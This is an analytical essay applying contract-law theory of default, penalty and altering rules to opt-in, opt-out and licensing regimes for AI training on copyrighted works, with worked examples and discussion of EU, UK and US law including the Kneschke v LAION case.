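# Choosing default rules for AI training consent: what contract law theory predicts for opt-in, opt-out and licensing

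## What default rules are and how they apply to AI training

Developers train generative AI models on large collections of text, images, music and computer code. Copyright covers much of this material, and most of the owners have never told any developer whether they agree to its use. Lawmakers and courts therefore have to decide what an owner's silence means. They can treat it as a refusal, so that the developer needs permission first, or they can let the developer go ahead until the owner objects. Contract lawyers call either rule a default rule, because it applies unless the parties choose otherwise. Since the 1980s, scholars of contract law have studied how to choose such rules and how people respond to them. Their work yields predictions about AI training that can be checked against the regimes in the European Union, the United Kingdom and the United States.

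### Where the copying happens

Copyright lets the owner of a work control certain acts, most importantly copying. It does not cover the facts and ideas in the work, which anyone may learn and reuse. A developer would need no permission if a model could learn facts from a news article without anyone copying the article, but in practice the developer makes copies at several points while building a model.

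The first copies are made during collection. A program called a crawler fetches web pages and saves their contents, or the developer takes a dataset that someone else has assembled. The UK government's *Report on Copyright and Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes two common types of dataset. Common Crawl scrapes the web on a vast scale and hosts the pages itself, while the LAION datasets pair image descriptions with links to images hosted elsewhere. Training on linked images still involves copying. The U.S. Copyright Office's *Copyright and Artificial Intelligence Part 3 Generative AI Training* points out that LAION's developers downloaded the images before discarding them, and that anyone who trains on the dataset has to download them again.

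Next the developer cleans the data by removing duplicates and filtering out harmful or low-quality items, and converts text into tokens, which are numbers that stand for words or parts of words. Moving files between storage systems, changing their format and saving filtered subsets all create more copies. A compressed version of a work can still count as a copy. The UK government gives the example of a drawing of a cartoon mouse. Under UK law, a heavily compressed version is still a copy if it keeps the creative choices in the drawing, such as the particular shape of the ears. People disagree about whether the most abstract compressed formats used in training retain that much.

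To begin training, the developer has to copy the dataset again, onto fast storage. Software then feeds the works to the model in batches. A language model predicts each token from those before it. The software compares the prediction with the real text and slightly adjusts the model's weights, the numbers that determine its output. In the U.S. Copyright Office's example, a sentence from *Pride and Prejudice* that begins "There are few people in England", the adjustment makes "people" a little more likely to follow "There are few". The process repeats for every token in the passage and then for an enormous number of other passages. According to the Office, the temporary copies of the works in each batch may last long enough to infringe, depending on the model, hardware and software.

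It is harder to determine whether the finished weights also contain copies. Google told the UK government that its models store "learned relationships" and are not databases. In *GEMA v OpenAI*, the Munich Regional Court treated song lyrics in a model's output as evidence that the model had memorised them. In *Getty Images v Stability AI*, an English court found no evidence that the image model Stable Diffusion contained the works at issue. That ruling was under appeal in March 2026.

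A default can be chosen before that question is answered, because the earlier copies are enough to involve copyright law. In the Copyright Office's view, deleting the data after training does not change the infringement analysis. Advocate General Szpunar, an independent adviser to the Court of Justice of the European Union, likewise found acts of reproduction under EU law both before and during training (*Opinion of Advocate General Szpunar*, 2026). According to the Court's press release on the case, *Conclusiones del Abogado General ante el Tribunal de Justicia* (2026), Szpunar also considers this copying generally lawful under the EU exception for text and data mining (TDM), the automated analysis of text and data to find patterns. The opinion does not bind the Court, which has not yet ruled.

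### Default, immutable and altering rules

A default rule is a legal rule that applies unless the parties agree otherwise. Suppose a shop sells a customer a kettle, neither of them mentions defects, and the kettle fails within a week. In many legal systems the shop is liable because the law adds a warranty to the sale. If the shop could have excluded the warranty by saying so, the warranty is a default rule. If the law makes any such disclaimer void, as UK law does when a trader sells goods to a consumer, the warranty is an immutable rule, which the parties cannot change by agreement.

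When a default can be changed, an altering rule specifies what someone must do to change it. One legal system might accept a disclaimer in the small print, while another might require the seller to point it out and explain it. Craswell (1998), in *Contract Law*, an encyclopedia entry on contract theory, shows why this choice matters. If a clause buried in a 30-page contract is enough, the buyer learns nothing from it. If the seller has to explain every clause, the buyer learns more, but the explanations may cost so much that sellers leave the default in place. An altering rule can thus turn a default into something close to an immutable rule, even though the parties remain formally free to change it.

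In an opt-in regime, a developer needs the owner's permission before training on a work. *On Opting Out of Copyright* (Nottingham, 2024) describes ordinary copyright as opt-in, since readers may not reuse a post on Nottingham's blog unless they have a licence or an exception applies. According to *Agentic Copyright, Data Scraping & AI Governance* (Jurcys and Fenwick, 2026), a bipartisan bill in the US Senate would apply this approach expressly to AI by making companies liable if they train on works without explicit consent. In an opt-out regime, the developer may train unless the owner has objected. The EU's general exception for text and data mining, in Article 4 of its 2019 copyright directive, works this way.

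Opt-in and opt-out describe what happens when the owner says nothing. Property rules and liability rules describe how strongly the law protects the owner. Under a property rule, nobody may use the work without the owner's consent, so the owner can name a price or refuse every offer. Under a liability rule, others may use the work if they pay a price set by a court, agency or statute. An Indian government working paper of December 2025 proposed a liability rule. Developers would receive a mandatory blanket licence for all lawfully accessed works, and a government agency would collect their payments and pass them on through organisations that represent copyright owners. Owners could not refuse, but would be due a share of the money.

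Under the EU opt-out, a property rule protects owners who object, but owners who don't object can neither veto the use of their works nor claim payment for it. This complicates the common description of opt-out as a middle way. *The Battle for Data* (Biga, 2026), a policy brief that Meta funded, calls the EU mechanism "a balanced approach" because it lets owners keep control of their works. Owners who opt out do keep control if the mechanism works, but for the rest, the outcome at the training stage is much the same as under a rule that permits all mining.

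### Where the analogy with contract strains

The shop and the customer have already agreed on a kettle and a price, and the default fills a gap in that agreement. A photographer and an AI company have typically agreed on nothing, and the photographer may not know that the company has copied anything. There are millions of owners and perhaps a few dozen developers of large models. Jurcys and Fenwick put the number of content licensing deals at about 280 in April 2026. Even if some of those deals cover many owners, most owners have no contract with a developer with gaps for a default to fill.

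This matters first because a sale has a price that can adjust. A shop that has to give a warranty can charge slightly more for the kettle, and a shop that gives none may have to charge less. Craswell explains that the parties to a contract usually both want to make their deal as valuable as possible, so the rule they would have chosen tends to be the efficient one (with exceptions, such as when they are badly informed or the deal affects third parties). Strangers have no deal to improve and no price to adjust, so a copyright default shifts wealth from one group to another, which a warranty default often does not. Biga makes a similar point from the developers' side of the debate, arguing that easier access to data means smaller direct benefits for its owners and that no arrangement maximises both.

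The two settings also differ in how people leave the default. Contracting parties change it together, so each has a chance to learn of the change. An owner who opts out of training acts alone, and the objection works only if the developer's systems detect it. Nottingham argues that owners will struggle to prove they objected consistently. A crawler may have found the same work on another site or at an earlier date, and websites commonly strip metadata from images, which can remove an embedded objection. Violations are even harder to detect. The customer can see that the kettle is broken, but the owner has no easy way to find out whether a model was trained on a particular work and has to rely on what the developer discloses.

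Developers can sometimes choose their default rule by choosing the country where they copy works for training. Copyright law is territorial, so that country's law governs the copying. The developer makes this choice alone, whereas the parties to a contract, who can often choose its governing law, do so jointly. Large AI firms told the UK government that they train their foundation models, the general-purpose models that other products are built on, outside the UK and usually in the United States.

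### Why the theory is still useful

Despite these differences, two parts of the theory carry over. The first is that the law must give silence some effect. Craswell observes that a court's refusal to enforce incomplete contracts is itself a default. For example, many jurisdictions won't enforce a contract for goods that omits the quantity, which amounts to setting the quantity at zero. Similarly, a legislature that declines to act on AI training leaves the existing copyright rule in force, with its existing winners and losers.

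The second is that someone must pay to change the default, and the amount depends on who has to act. In an invented example, 600 of 1,000 illustrators would accept training on their work and 400 would not. If objecting takes £30 worth of an illustrator's time, opt-out costs the 400 a total of £12,000. If a developer can ask for permission at £10 per person, opt-in costs £10,000, even though the developer has to ask all 1,000. Opt-in is then cheaper, although most illustrators would have said yes. If the two unit costs were swapped, opt-out would cost £4,000 and opt-in £30,000. Craswell argues more generally that counting how many people prefer each rule does not identify the best default, because the costs of leaving it differ from party to party.

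Many of the 400 would never object. An illustrator who expects training to cost her £20 will not spend £30 to prevent it, and others will not know they can object. Contract scholars call a default sticky when people keep it even though another rule would suit them better. They have also proposed penalty defaults, which deliberately disadvantage the better-informed party so that it must reveal what it knows to escape the default. Both ideas are relevant to AI training, where developers know what they have copied and owners usually do not.

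The relative importance of the theory's parts changes when the parties have never dealt with each other. It is harder to say what most of them would have agreed to, and the altering rule matters more, because a one-sided objection achieves nothing if developers cannot read it or can safely ignore it. Even Biga, who favours opt-out over opt-in, argues that opt-out is effective only if objections are standardised and machine-readable and the criteria for their validity are clear.

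### Three regimes and three tests

The EU, the UK and the US have different default rules. UK law generally requires permission, with narrow exceptions. US developers rely on fair use, a doctrine that allows some copying without permission. Courts decide whether it applies case by case, using four factors.

| | What silence means | Who must act to change that | What follows if the rule is ignored |
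|---|---|---|---|
| EU | The developer may train on works it can lawfully access | The owner, by a machine-readable objection for online works | The exception no longer applies and the copying infringes |
| UK | The developer generally needs permission | The developer, by obtaining a licence | Copying in the UK infringes; local law governs copying abroad |
| US | Unsettled until a court rules on fair use | The owner, by suing, or the developer, by buying a licence | Liability if the fair use defence fails, none if it succeeds |

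Three tests make it possible to compare these regimes, and the licensing schemes that might replace or supplement them.

**Who bears the information costs?** Information costs are the costs of learning the law, identifying the other party and finding out how a work is used. As Nottingham sets out, under opt-in anyone who wants to reuse a work must obtain a licence and prove it if challenged, while the owner must look for misuse. Under opt-out, the owner must still look for misuse and must also prove the objection. A regime does badly on this test if it gives a task to the side less able to do it.

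**The default shapes bargaining by changing each side's outside option**, meaning what it gets if there is no agreement. Suppose an archive is worth £1 million to a developer, and its use in training would cost the publisher £200,000 in lost sales. Under opt-in, the developer gets nothing without a deal, so any price between those two sums leaves both sides better off. Under opt-out, if the publisher stays silent, the developer already has the archive and has no reason to pay for it. If the publisher objects effectively, a deal can again benefit both sides, though the cost of objecting reduces the total gain. In the US, the alternative to a deal may be a lawsuit that either side could lose. Some large owners have still obtained substantial sums there. Jurcys and Fenwick, for example, cite reports that OpenAI's agreement with News Corp was worth over $250 million.

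A default rule that strengthens rightholders may do little for authors, because the rightholder is often someone else. Reddit has let Google and OpenAI train on its users' posts, relying on a licence in its terms of service. The Creators' Rights Alliance, an umbrella body for writers, illustrators and others, told the UK government that few licensing deals benefit individual creators and that any payments will be very small. A strict national default may also bind mainly small developers, because large companies can move their training to a country with more permissive law, while smaller ones often lack the resources.

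## Hadley v Baxendale and the theory of default rules

The modern theory of default rules grew out of Hadley v Baxendale, an English case about a late delivery. In May 1853 the crankshaft of the steam engine at a Gloucester flour mill broke, and the mill stopped. The Hadleys, who ran the mill, gave the shaft to the carriers Pickford & Co to take to an engineering firm in Greenwich, which needed it as the pattern for a new one. The carriers' neglect delayed the delivery by several days. The mill stood idle for those extra days, and the Hadleys sued for their lost profits.

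A jury found for the mill owners, but in 1854 the Court of Exchequer ordered a new trial and held that the jury should have ignored the lost profit. The judges reasoned that a miller who sends off a broken shaft may well have a spare, so the carriers had no reason to expect that a delay would keep the mill shut. Courts across the common law world still follow the rule in *Hadley v Baxendale*. *Information and the Scope of Liability for Breach of Contract* (Bebchuk and Shavell, 1991) quotes the rule, under which a party that breaks a contract owes damages only for losses that arise "according to the usual course of things", or that were "in the contemplation of both parties" when they made the contract.

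According to the published law report, the Hadleys' servant told the carriers' clerk that the mill had stopped and that the shaft had to go at once. The judges nevertheless decided the case as if the carriers had known only that they were carrying a broken shaft for a miller.

### Majoritarian and penalty defaults

Until the late 1980s most contract scholars assumed that a default should match what the parties would have agreed on. Craswell gives two reasons for such a majoritarian default. Some events are so unlikely that nobody will pay to write a clause about them, so the default will apply and should be a good rule. For other events a clause would be worth writing, and a default that already matches it saves the parties the expense.

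Ian Ayres and Robert Gertner complicated this picture in *Filling Gaps in Incomplete Contracts* (1989), using *Hadley* as their main illustration. A miller knows what a late shaft will cost him, and the carrier does not. If the carrier owed the full loss, the miller could keep quiet and still be fully covered at the ordinary price. Under *Hadley* he can recover only the ordinary loss, so a miller with more at stake has a reason to tell the carrier before shipment. The carrier can then take more care and charge for it. Ayres and Gertner called this kind of rule a penalty default.

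Ben-Shahar (2004), in *'Agreeing to Disagree'*, compares majoritarian and penalty defaults with an example. A landlord and a tenant agree on everything except the rent, and comparable properties rent for between $3,000 and $5,000 a month. A court applying a majoritarian default would choose a figure near the middle, perhaps $4,000. If the landlord drafted the vague contract, a court applying a penalty default might set $3,000, to give landlords a reason to write the rent down. Ben-Shahar proposes a different rule for parties who deliberately left the rent open because they could not agree. Whoever sues should get the terms most favourable to the other side, so a tenant could enforce the lease only at $5,000 and a landlord only at $3,000.

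On this view the right default depends on why the contract is silent. For AI training, it likewise depends on why an owner has said nothing. She may not mind, may never have heard of the dataset, or may be waiting for an offer. A majoritarian default suits owners who don't mind, but it works poorly for owners who have never heard of the dataset, because their silence is not evidence of what they want.

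### When people speak up

An example shows how a default rule can lead people to disclose information or withhold it. Suppose a carrier serves 100 shippers. Ninety would lose £50 if their goods arrived late and ten would lose £500, but the carrier cannot tell them apart. Ordinary carriage costs the carrier £10 and has a 10% chance of delay. Express carriage costs £20 more and cuts that chance to 2%. The extra cost is worthwhile for the high-loss shippers, whose expected loss falls by £40, but not for the others, whose expected loss falls by £4. Competition keeps prices equal to costs. Telling the carrier about an unusual loss, or agreeing a special limit on liability, takes £5 worth of a shipper's time.

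Under a *Hadley* rule, the carrier owes a silent shipper at most £50. It charges £15, which is the £10 cost plus a 10% chance of paying £50. A high-loss shipper who stays silent pays £15 and bears an expected uninsured loss of £45, so the shipment costs him £60. If he tells the carrier about his potential loss, it sends his goods by express, covers his whole loss and charges £40. With £5 for the trouble of telling the carrier, his total is £45, which leaves him £15 better off. The ten high-loss shippers therefore speak and the ninety others do not, so the carrier can tell the two groups apart, which economists call a separating outcome.

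Suppose instead that the carrier owes every shipper the full loss. It charges everyone £19.50, which covers the average risk. The high-loss shippers say nothing, because they get full cover at less than half the price they would pay if the carrier knew about them. The low-loss shippers overpay by £4.50, but telling the carrier would take £5 of their time, so they stay silent too. In this pooling outcome, all the goods travel by ordinary service, and the £20 gain from sending each of the ten valuable shipments by express is lost.

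Schwartz and Scott (2016), in *The Common Law of Contract and the Default Rule Project*, give the general condition. A high-loss shipper speaks when

*v*ₕ − *v*ₗ > *p*ₕ − *p*ₗ + *c*

Here *v*ₕ − *v*ₗ is what he gains from a contract that fits his real loss, *p*ₕ − *p*ₗ is the rise in price, and *c* is the cost of asking. In the example, his £45 gain is more than the £25 rise in price plus the £5 cost of asking. If asking cost £25, the total would be £50, and he would stay silent under the *Hadley* rule too.

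The better default also depends on the size of each group. With ninety high-loss shippers and ten low-loss ones, both rules would separate the groups, but the *Hadley* rule would make ninety people speak, at a total cost of £450, while full compensation would make only ten speak, at a cost of £50. Schwartz and Scott conclude that, other things being equal, the default should put the burden of speaking on the smaller group. The best rule may also lie between full compensation and the *Hadley* rule. In a 2006 symposium on default rules (*Florida State University Law Review*, Volume 33, Number 3), Oren Bar-Gill modelled many types of buyer instead of two and found that when communication costs little, the best cap on damages is well above the average buyer's loss.

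### How people leave a default

The £5 cost of speaking decided the outcome in that example, and lawmakers partly control this cost. In *Regulating Opt-Out* (2012), Ayres complained that scholars had spent two decades on the content of defaults and almost no time on altering rules, his term for rules that set necessary or sufficient conditions for leaving a default.

An altering rule, which sets out how people can change a default, may state necessary or sufficient conditions for doing so. Under the Uniform Commercial Code, the model statute that governs most American sales of goods, a seller who wants to exclude the implied warranty of merchantability (roughly, that the goods are of ordinary quality) must normally mention merchantability. The Code also lets the seller write that the goods come "with all faults", so in practice either wording is sufficient. Telemarketers in the United States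 may call a home landline by default, and the altering rule is the set of steps a household takes to join the do-not-call list.

Ayres gives the example of a Thai restaurant that served him mild food by default. He repeatedly asked for very, very hot food but received a dish that the server later rated "only a three". When he asked which words would have worked, the server would not tell him. Website owners are in much the same position if they can object to training in several ways and no one has settled which of them a developer must respect.

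Lawmakers often want to make a default as easy as possible to change, but Ayres gives two reasons to make it harder. First, people may change a default without understanding what they are giving up, and requiring clear wording, or even a short test, can reduce such mistakes. Second, changing a default may harm outsiders or the parties themselves. If the harm is too slight to justify an immutable rule, the law can instead make the default harder to change. Ayres calls the result a sticky or "quasi-mandatory" default.

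Many defaults are sticky unintentionally. Schwartz and Scott define stickiness as a high cost of contracting out relative to the gain, and drafting is only part of that cost. *On the Stickiness of Default Rules*, by Omri Ben-Shahar and John Pottow in the Florida State University Law Review symposium, points out that the other party may draw inferences from a request to change the default. If a buyer asks for an unusually generous warranty, the seller may suspect that he will treat the product carelessly or conclude that he can pay more, so the buyer may keep a warranty he dislikes to avoid giving that impression. For training opt-outs, the share of websites that leave AI crawlers unrestricted roughly indicates stickiness, though some of their owners will have no objection.

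Schwartz and Scott think lawmakers should hardly ever make defaults sticky on purpose. A penalty default works only if people contract out of it, so making that difficult defeats its purpose. If lawmakers are sure that one rule is best, they may as well make it immutable. Schwartz and Scott accept one exception, a requirement of clear and conspicuous wording, which makes a default harder to leave but helps the other party understand the contract. Ayres answers that people differ, so an obstacle can stop those who would leave the default by mistake and still let those with a strong reason leave. Schwartz and Scott reply that lawmakers could not know enough about either group to decide how difficult leaving should be.

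One can defend an opt-out regime for AI training as a way of getting owners to state their wishes, but the defence fails if objecting takes too much time or money. Developers then use the work of owners who would have objected, and cannot tell from an owner's silence whether the owner consents.

An altering rule also has to fit the rules around it. In *Collapsing Illusions*, Burton (2016) imagines a contract for a new sailboat "of the first quality". The buyer must accept the boat even if it is defective, report any defect within a week and sue within thirty days of delivery. If the seller promises repairs and does nothing, the time to sue will probably run out before the buyer realises, so the promise of quality is worth very little. A right to opt out of training could be worth just as little if the owner cannot find out about the copying, or learns of it only after the developer has trained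 the model.

### Defaults and bargaining power

Majoritarian theory doesn't tell courts how to fill in a missing price, a problem that Ben-Shahar (2009) tries to solve in *A Bargaining Power Theory of Default Rules*. Both parties to a sale want the deal to be as valuable as possible, but they have opposing interests in the price, since the seller loses whatever the buyer saves. A court that asks which price the parties would jointly have wanted will therefore find no answer. In the American case *Oglebay Norton v Armco*, the price formula in a long contract for shipping iron ore stopped working. The court thought that anything from $5.00 to $7.44 a ton was reasonable, and it ordered the two companies' chief executives to meet and mediate future prices.

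Ben-Shahar proposes that default rules copy the bargain the parties would probably have struck, so when a contract omits the price, the default price should favour the stronger party. He concedes that this looks unfair, but argues that a default set against a strong party achieves little, because that party will contract out of it and both sides will have wasted money on the drafting.

The proposal does not transfer well to copyright. Bargaining power depends partly on what each side gets if they make no deal, and in AI training the default largely sets that. Lawmakers who tried to base the default on bargaining power would therefore be measuring something that their own choice partly determines.

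His warning about strong parties is more useful. Suppose a legislature gives every author the right to refuse training. A publisher with a standard contract, or a platform with standard terms of service, can make transfer of that right a condition of publication. An author with few alternatives will usually sign. The legislature could prevent this by making the right impossible to transfer, which would turn part of the scheme into an immutable rule.

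### Can lawmakers choose good defaults?

The first doubt about the theory is whether penalty defaults exist. Posner (2006) denied that they do in *There Are No Penalty Default Rules in Contract Law*, and Schwartz and Scott later reached a similar conclusion with a different argument. Ayres replied in the same symposium as Posner, in *Ya-Huh: There Are and Should Be Penalty Defaults*. He counts as a penalty default any rule that induces a party to reveal private information. His opening example is a Wisconsin statute that sets an interest rate for consumer loans, so that a lender who wants to charge more has to say so.

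Schwartz and Scott object that this definition is too broad, because changing any default reveals something. They would reserve the term for cases in which the information helps the parties perform the contract better. The disagreement is partly about labels. In the shipping example, the *Hadley* rule is what the ninety low-loss shippers want and a penalty only for the other ten, so either label is fair. The labels matter even less for legislation. In the same Florida State University Law Review issue, Bradley Karkkainen described environmental rules that bind a firm only if it fails to make satisfactory arrangements of its own, and argued that they draw out information. A statute on AI training could deliberately include such a penalty, whatever judges have done in contract cases.

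The economist Eric Maskin questioned whether penalty defaults are needed. As Schwartz and Scott explain his argument, the carrier could promise all shippers full compensation and offer a small discount to those who state what they stand to lose. Since the discount doesn't depend on the amount, even a high-loss shipper gains by stating it, and the carrier learns what each stands to lose without any help from the law. The scheme requires that these statements be easy to make and credible, and that shippers come to the carrier, whereas an AI developer never meets most of the owners whose work it copies.

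Adler (1999), in *The Questionable Ascent of Hadley v. Baxendale*, raised a different objection, that the standard analysis treats the loss from a breach as a known sum when losses are uncertain, even to the person who will bear them. This is a serious problem for AI training. An illustrator cannot easily work out how much a model trained on her drawings will cost her in future commissions, and a penalty default cannot make her reveal a loss she does not know.

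The broadest criticism concerns what lawmakers would need to know. Schwartz and Scott imagine that a share α of contracting pairs would each gain *b*₁ from one rule, while the rest would each gain *b*₂ from another. The first rule is better only if

α*b*₁ > (1 − α)*b*₂

Suppose two-thirds of the pairs gain £100 each from the first rule. The second rule is still better if the other third would gain more than £200 each from it. If they would gain £220 each, a lawmaker who picks the rule most pairs prefer picks the wrong one. But if the minority would also gain £50 each from the first rule, they lose only £170 each by not getting the second, and the first rule is better. Any further fact, such as the cost of contracting out, can change the result again.

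Schwartz and Scott wrote about the committees of professors and lawyers who draft America's model commercial codes. These committees cannot hold hearings and have no money for studies. Schwartz and Scott think courts do better, because a judge-made default survives only if businesses in many trades keep leaving it in place. When manufacturers began to disclaim the implied warranty of merchantability in the 1930s, for instance, courts no longer had contracts to apply it to. Committees under pressure from strong lobbies on several sides tend either to change nothing, because the lobbies block each other, or to adopt a vague standard such as "reasonable" and leave the hard question to judges.

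This criticism applies only partly to AI training. Schwartz and Scott limit it to contracts between businesses and distinguish property law, which creates the rights that people later trade. A copyright owner who has made no contract cannot show that she accepts a default by leaving a gap in one, so the default's survival is weak evidence that owners accept it. Legislatures can also hold hearings and commission research. But the facts they would need about training, such as how many owners object and how much each would lose, are at least as hard to collect as the facts in Schwartz and Scott's example, termination clauses in the electronics trade.

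Burton agrees that nobody can discover what most parties want from a term in isolation, but he thinks a court can ask what the parties before it should have agreed on, given the rest of their contract. Strangers have no contract, so a judge would have to look at the circumstances of the copying instead, which makes the result harder to predict and more expensive to obtain.

All these writers judge a default mainly by how it affects future behaviour. Stone, in *Democratic Defaults* (2026), thinks this leaves out what the parties owe each other. If contract law exists only to increase total welfare, Stone argues, contractual duties are really owed to society, and a court could override them whenever a breach would do more good. Theories based on consent also have a problem, because someone who dislikes a default may keep it only because negotiation costs too much. She has accepted the rule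 to save money, which doesn't mean she endorses it. Her consent means still less if the other side has withheld relevant information.

In Stone's own account, the parties have the moral authority to work out together what is fair between them, and a court should help them do so once a dispute arises. Stone therefore supports majoritarian defaults, though not for their efficiency. A rule based on the typical case gives the parties a neutral starting point without requiring the judge to dictate what is just in their particular relationship.

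An economist might respond that a court still has to find out what is typical. Stone's proposal also assumes two parties who are trying in good faith to treat each other fairly, which is a lot to expect of an AI company and a photographer it has never heard of. The argument about consent applies to copyright better than the proposal does. An illustrator who fails to object because objecting would take her a day has not consented to the training, though a legislature may have other good reasons to allow it.

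### Private information on both sides of AI training

In *Hadley* only the carriers lacked relevant information, whereas in AI training each side knows things that the other needs. A developer knows which works it copied and can best estimate what they are worth to it. Owners know who they are, which a developer often cannot tell from a web page, and they know whether they object and what price they would accept.

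Penalty default theory can therefore support either opt-in or opt-out. Opt-in disadvantages the developer, which must find the owner and reveal its interest in the work before it may copy, while opt-out disadvantages the owner, who must identify herself or her work and announce her objection. Craswell notes that it may be unclear which party to a contract is better informed, and that the law must then choose between a general answer and a case-by-case one. In AI training, each side is better informed about something, so the choice of default depends on which missing information causes more harm. If developers would gladly pay but cannot find the owners, opt-out gives owners a reason to come forward. If the problem is that owners never learn of the copying, opt-out does not help, because owners who object still don't learn what is in a developer's dataset.

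Opt-out and opt-in also differ in how reliably they penalise silence. Under opt-out, an owner who says nothing automatically loses control of the work. Under opt-in, a developer that says nothing and copies anyway suffers only if someone catches it. Suppose a licence would cost £4 and a court would award £40 for unlicensed copying. If the chance of being caught is below one in ten, the developer saves money on average by keeping quiet, and the penalty default fails to make it disclose the information. Opt-in therefore needs a second rule that deters concealment, such as a duty to disclose training data or the presumption of use proposed in Europe, under which a developer would have to rebut a claim that it used a work.

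Even a penalty that developers cannot avoid may have little effect. *Penalty Default Rules in Insurance Law* (Boardman, 2013) examines the rule that courts read unclear insurance policies against the insurer, which should in theory encourage insurers to write clearly. Boardman argues that the incentive is weak because the rule burdens every insurer equally and customers pay for it. Developers who all faced the same penalty for poor disclosure might likewise pass the cost on. The comparison is weaker if some developers train in countries without the penalty, since the others would then be at a disadvantage and have more reason to escape it by disclosing or moving.

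Information is also useless to a recipient who cannot act on it. Craswell's example is a mass business that cannot adjust its product or price for individual customers and so gains nothing from learning about them. A developer that collects billions of web pages is such a business, so opt-out works as a penalty default only if software can read the objections.

### A worked example with 1,000 works

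An invented market of 1,000 works, each with a different owner, shows how these considerations combine. Each work is worth £5 to a developer. Training on a work harms its owner by £1 for 800 of the works and by £20 for the other 200. In the best outcome, the developer uses only the 800 works whose owners lose £1. Each use then creates a net gain of £4, or £3,200 in total.

Suppose first that making a contract costs £15. Under opt-in there are no deals, because no one will spend £15 to gain £4, and the whole £3,200 is lost. Under opt-out the result depends on the cost of objecting. If objecting costs £4, the 200 badly harmed owners object, since each avoids £20 of harm, and the other 800 do not. The developer uses only works whose benefit exceeds their harm, and the only loss is the £800 spent on objections. If objecting costs £25, nobody objects. The developer then also uses the 200 works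 that each do £20 of harm for £5 of benefit, and the loss is £3,000.

If a contract costs £1 and the developer can identify the willing owners, it makes 800 contracts under opt-in and spends £800 on them. The loss is the same as under opt-out with cheap objections, but under opt-in the owners are paid.

| Default and costs | Works used | Value lost | Effect on developer | Effect on owners |
|---|---|---|---|---|
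| Opt-in, contract costs £15 | 0 | £3,200 | £0 | £0 |
| Opt-out, objection costs £4 | 800 | £800 | +£4,000 | −£1,600 |
| Opt-out, objection costs £25 | 1,000 | £3,000 | +£5,000 | −£4,800 |
| Opt-in, contract costs £1 | 800 | £800 | +£1,200 | +£1,200 |

The figures in the last row are for a developer who pays £2.50 per work and also covers the cost of the contract. A different price would change how the two sides divide the £2,400, but not the total.

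Neither default is better in general. Opt-out loses less when contracts are expensive and objections are cheap, but its advantage nearly disappears when both are expensive. The example also shows a limit of the efficiency test. Two of the regimes each lose exactly £800, yet owners as a group end up £1,600 worse off under one and £1,200 better off under the other. Someone who cares only about total value has no reason to prefer either, so the choice has to rest on a view about who should benefit.

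Suppose now that an objection still costs £4, but developers detect and respect only half of them, rather than all of them as assumed so far. The 200 owners still object, because an even chance of avoiding £20 of harm is worth £10. They spend £800, and the developer uses 100 of their works anyway, at a net loss of £15 each. The total loss rises from £800 to £2,300. If only a quarter of objections worked, the loss would be £3,050, slightly more than if nobody had objected, because the £800 spent on objecting would prevent only £750 of losses. Once the success rate falls below one in five, an objection is worth less than £4 and rational owners stop objecting. An observer who saw few objections might then wrongly conclude that few owners minded.

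### Five predictions

The theory leads to five predictions about actual regimes.

1. Under an opt-out, most owners will stay silent. Objections will come mainly from those who can object cheaply for many works at once, such as large publishers and platforms, even if others suffer more. Where objecting also costs an owner something else of value, such as visitors from a search engine, even badly harmed owners will hold back.
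2. An opt-out will bring out some owners' objections but leave developers' copying hidden. Developers will disclose what they used only if a separate rule makes silence expensive.
3. Developers will pay owners who can withhold their works or credibly threaten to sue, and who can license many works in one contract. Individual owners will see little money unless a collective licence makes contracts much cheaper.
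4. Rights that the law gives to authors will often pass by contract to publishers and platforms, which will then decide about training and keep most of the payment.
5. Lawmakers who face strong lobbies on both sides will tend to keep the existing default or adopt a vague standard that leaves the hard question to the courts.

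## The EU rule: training is allowed unless the owner objects

The EU adopted its opt-out in April 2019 as part of the Directive on Copyright in the Digital Single Market, more than three years before OpenAI released ChatGPT. Member states then had to write the directive into national law. According to *LAION Round 2* (2025), an analysis by the digital policy think tank Open Future, courts in the EU had by December 2025 consistently treated copying for AI training as a form of text and data mining.

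### Articles 3 and 4

Under the general default in Article 4, anyone, including a commercial AI company, may copy works for mining if they have lawful access to the works and the owner has not expressly reserved the right to mine them. They may keep the copies for as long as the mining requires. If either condition fails, the developer needs a licence.

The lawful access condition gives publishers another way to leave the default. A newspaper that puts its archive behind a paywall keeps out any developer that has not paid, even if the newspaper has never objected to mining. But a developer could buy a subscription, so a careful publisher will object as well.

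Article 3 is a separate exception for research organisations, such as universities, and for cultural heritage institutions, such as libraries and museums. For scientific research, they may mine any work they can lawfully access. Owners cannot opt out, and Article 7 makes any contract term that forbids such mining unenforceable, so Article 3 is an immutable rule for owners. A university laboratory can mine a photograph for research even when the owner's opt-out prevents a company from mining it.

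An owner leaves the Article 4 default by reserving their rights, and the rules on the form of that reservation are the altering rule. For content that is publicly available online, Article 4(3) requires the owner to object "in an appropriate manner, such as machine-readable means". A recital, an explanatory paragraph before the articles, counts both metadata and a website's terms and conditions as machine-readable means. Ayres distinguished necessary from sufficient conditions for leaving a default, and the words "such as" suggest that a machine-readable objection is sufficient. German law makes a machine-readable objection necessary for online works.

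Neither law specifies what a machine must be able to do with the objection. Any crawler can copy a sentence from a website's terms of use, but in 2019 hardly any could interpret it.

### The LAION case

This gap determined the outcome of a German case about a stock photograph. The photographer, Robert Kneschke, had licensed the picture to an agency, which put a watermarked copy on its website. LAION, a non-profit association, downloaded images from the web addresses listed in an existing dataset and used software to check whether each image matched its description. It discarded the mismatches and published links to the remaining images with their descriptions, 5.85 billion pairs in all.

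The agency's terms of use banned "automated programs, applets, bots or the like" from the site for any purpose, including downloading, indexing and scraping (quoted in the law firm CMS's *Vervielfältigung eines Fotos für Erstellung eines KI-Trainingsdatensatzes zulässig*). The website's source code contained the same wording. Kneschke argued that this wording was a valid reservation.

The Hamburg Regional Court dismissed Kneschke's claim in September 2024, relying on the research exception. It suggested in passing that the agency's terms might be machine-readable, because large language models can process ordinary text. On 10 December 2025 the Higher Regional Court dismissed his appeal and took the opposite view of the terms. According to its press release, *KI und Urheberrecht* (Hanseatisches Oberlandesgericht, 2025), the general exception covered the copying because the reservation did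 not have the required form. CMS reports that the court required software to be able to interpret the text, not just capture it, so that an automated process leaves the reserved works alone. Kneschke had not shown that software could do this in the second half of 2021, when LAION downloaded his picture.

The court thus judged the form of an objection by the technology available when the copying took place. The same sentence might be a valid objection to a download today. According to Bird & Bird's *Higher Regional Court Hamburg Confirms AI Training was Permitted (Kneschke v. LAION)*, another law firm's summary, the judges left open whether a developer must write its own software when standard tools cannot read an objection. Kneschke had argued that such a tool would have been easy to program in 2021, but he raised the point too late.

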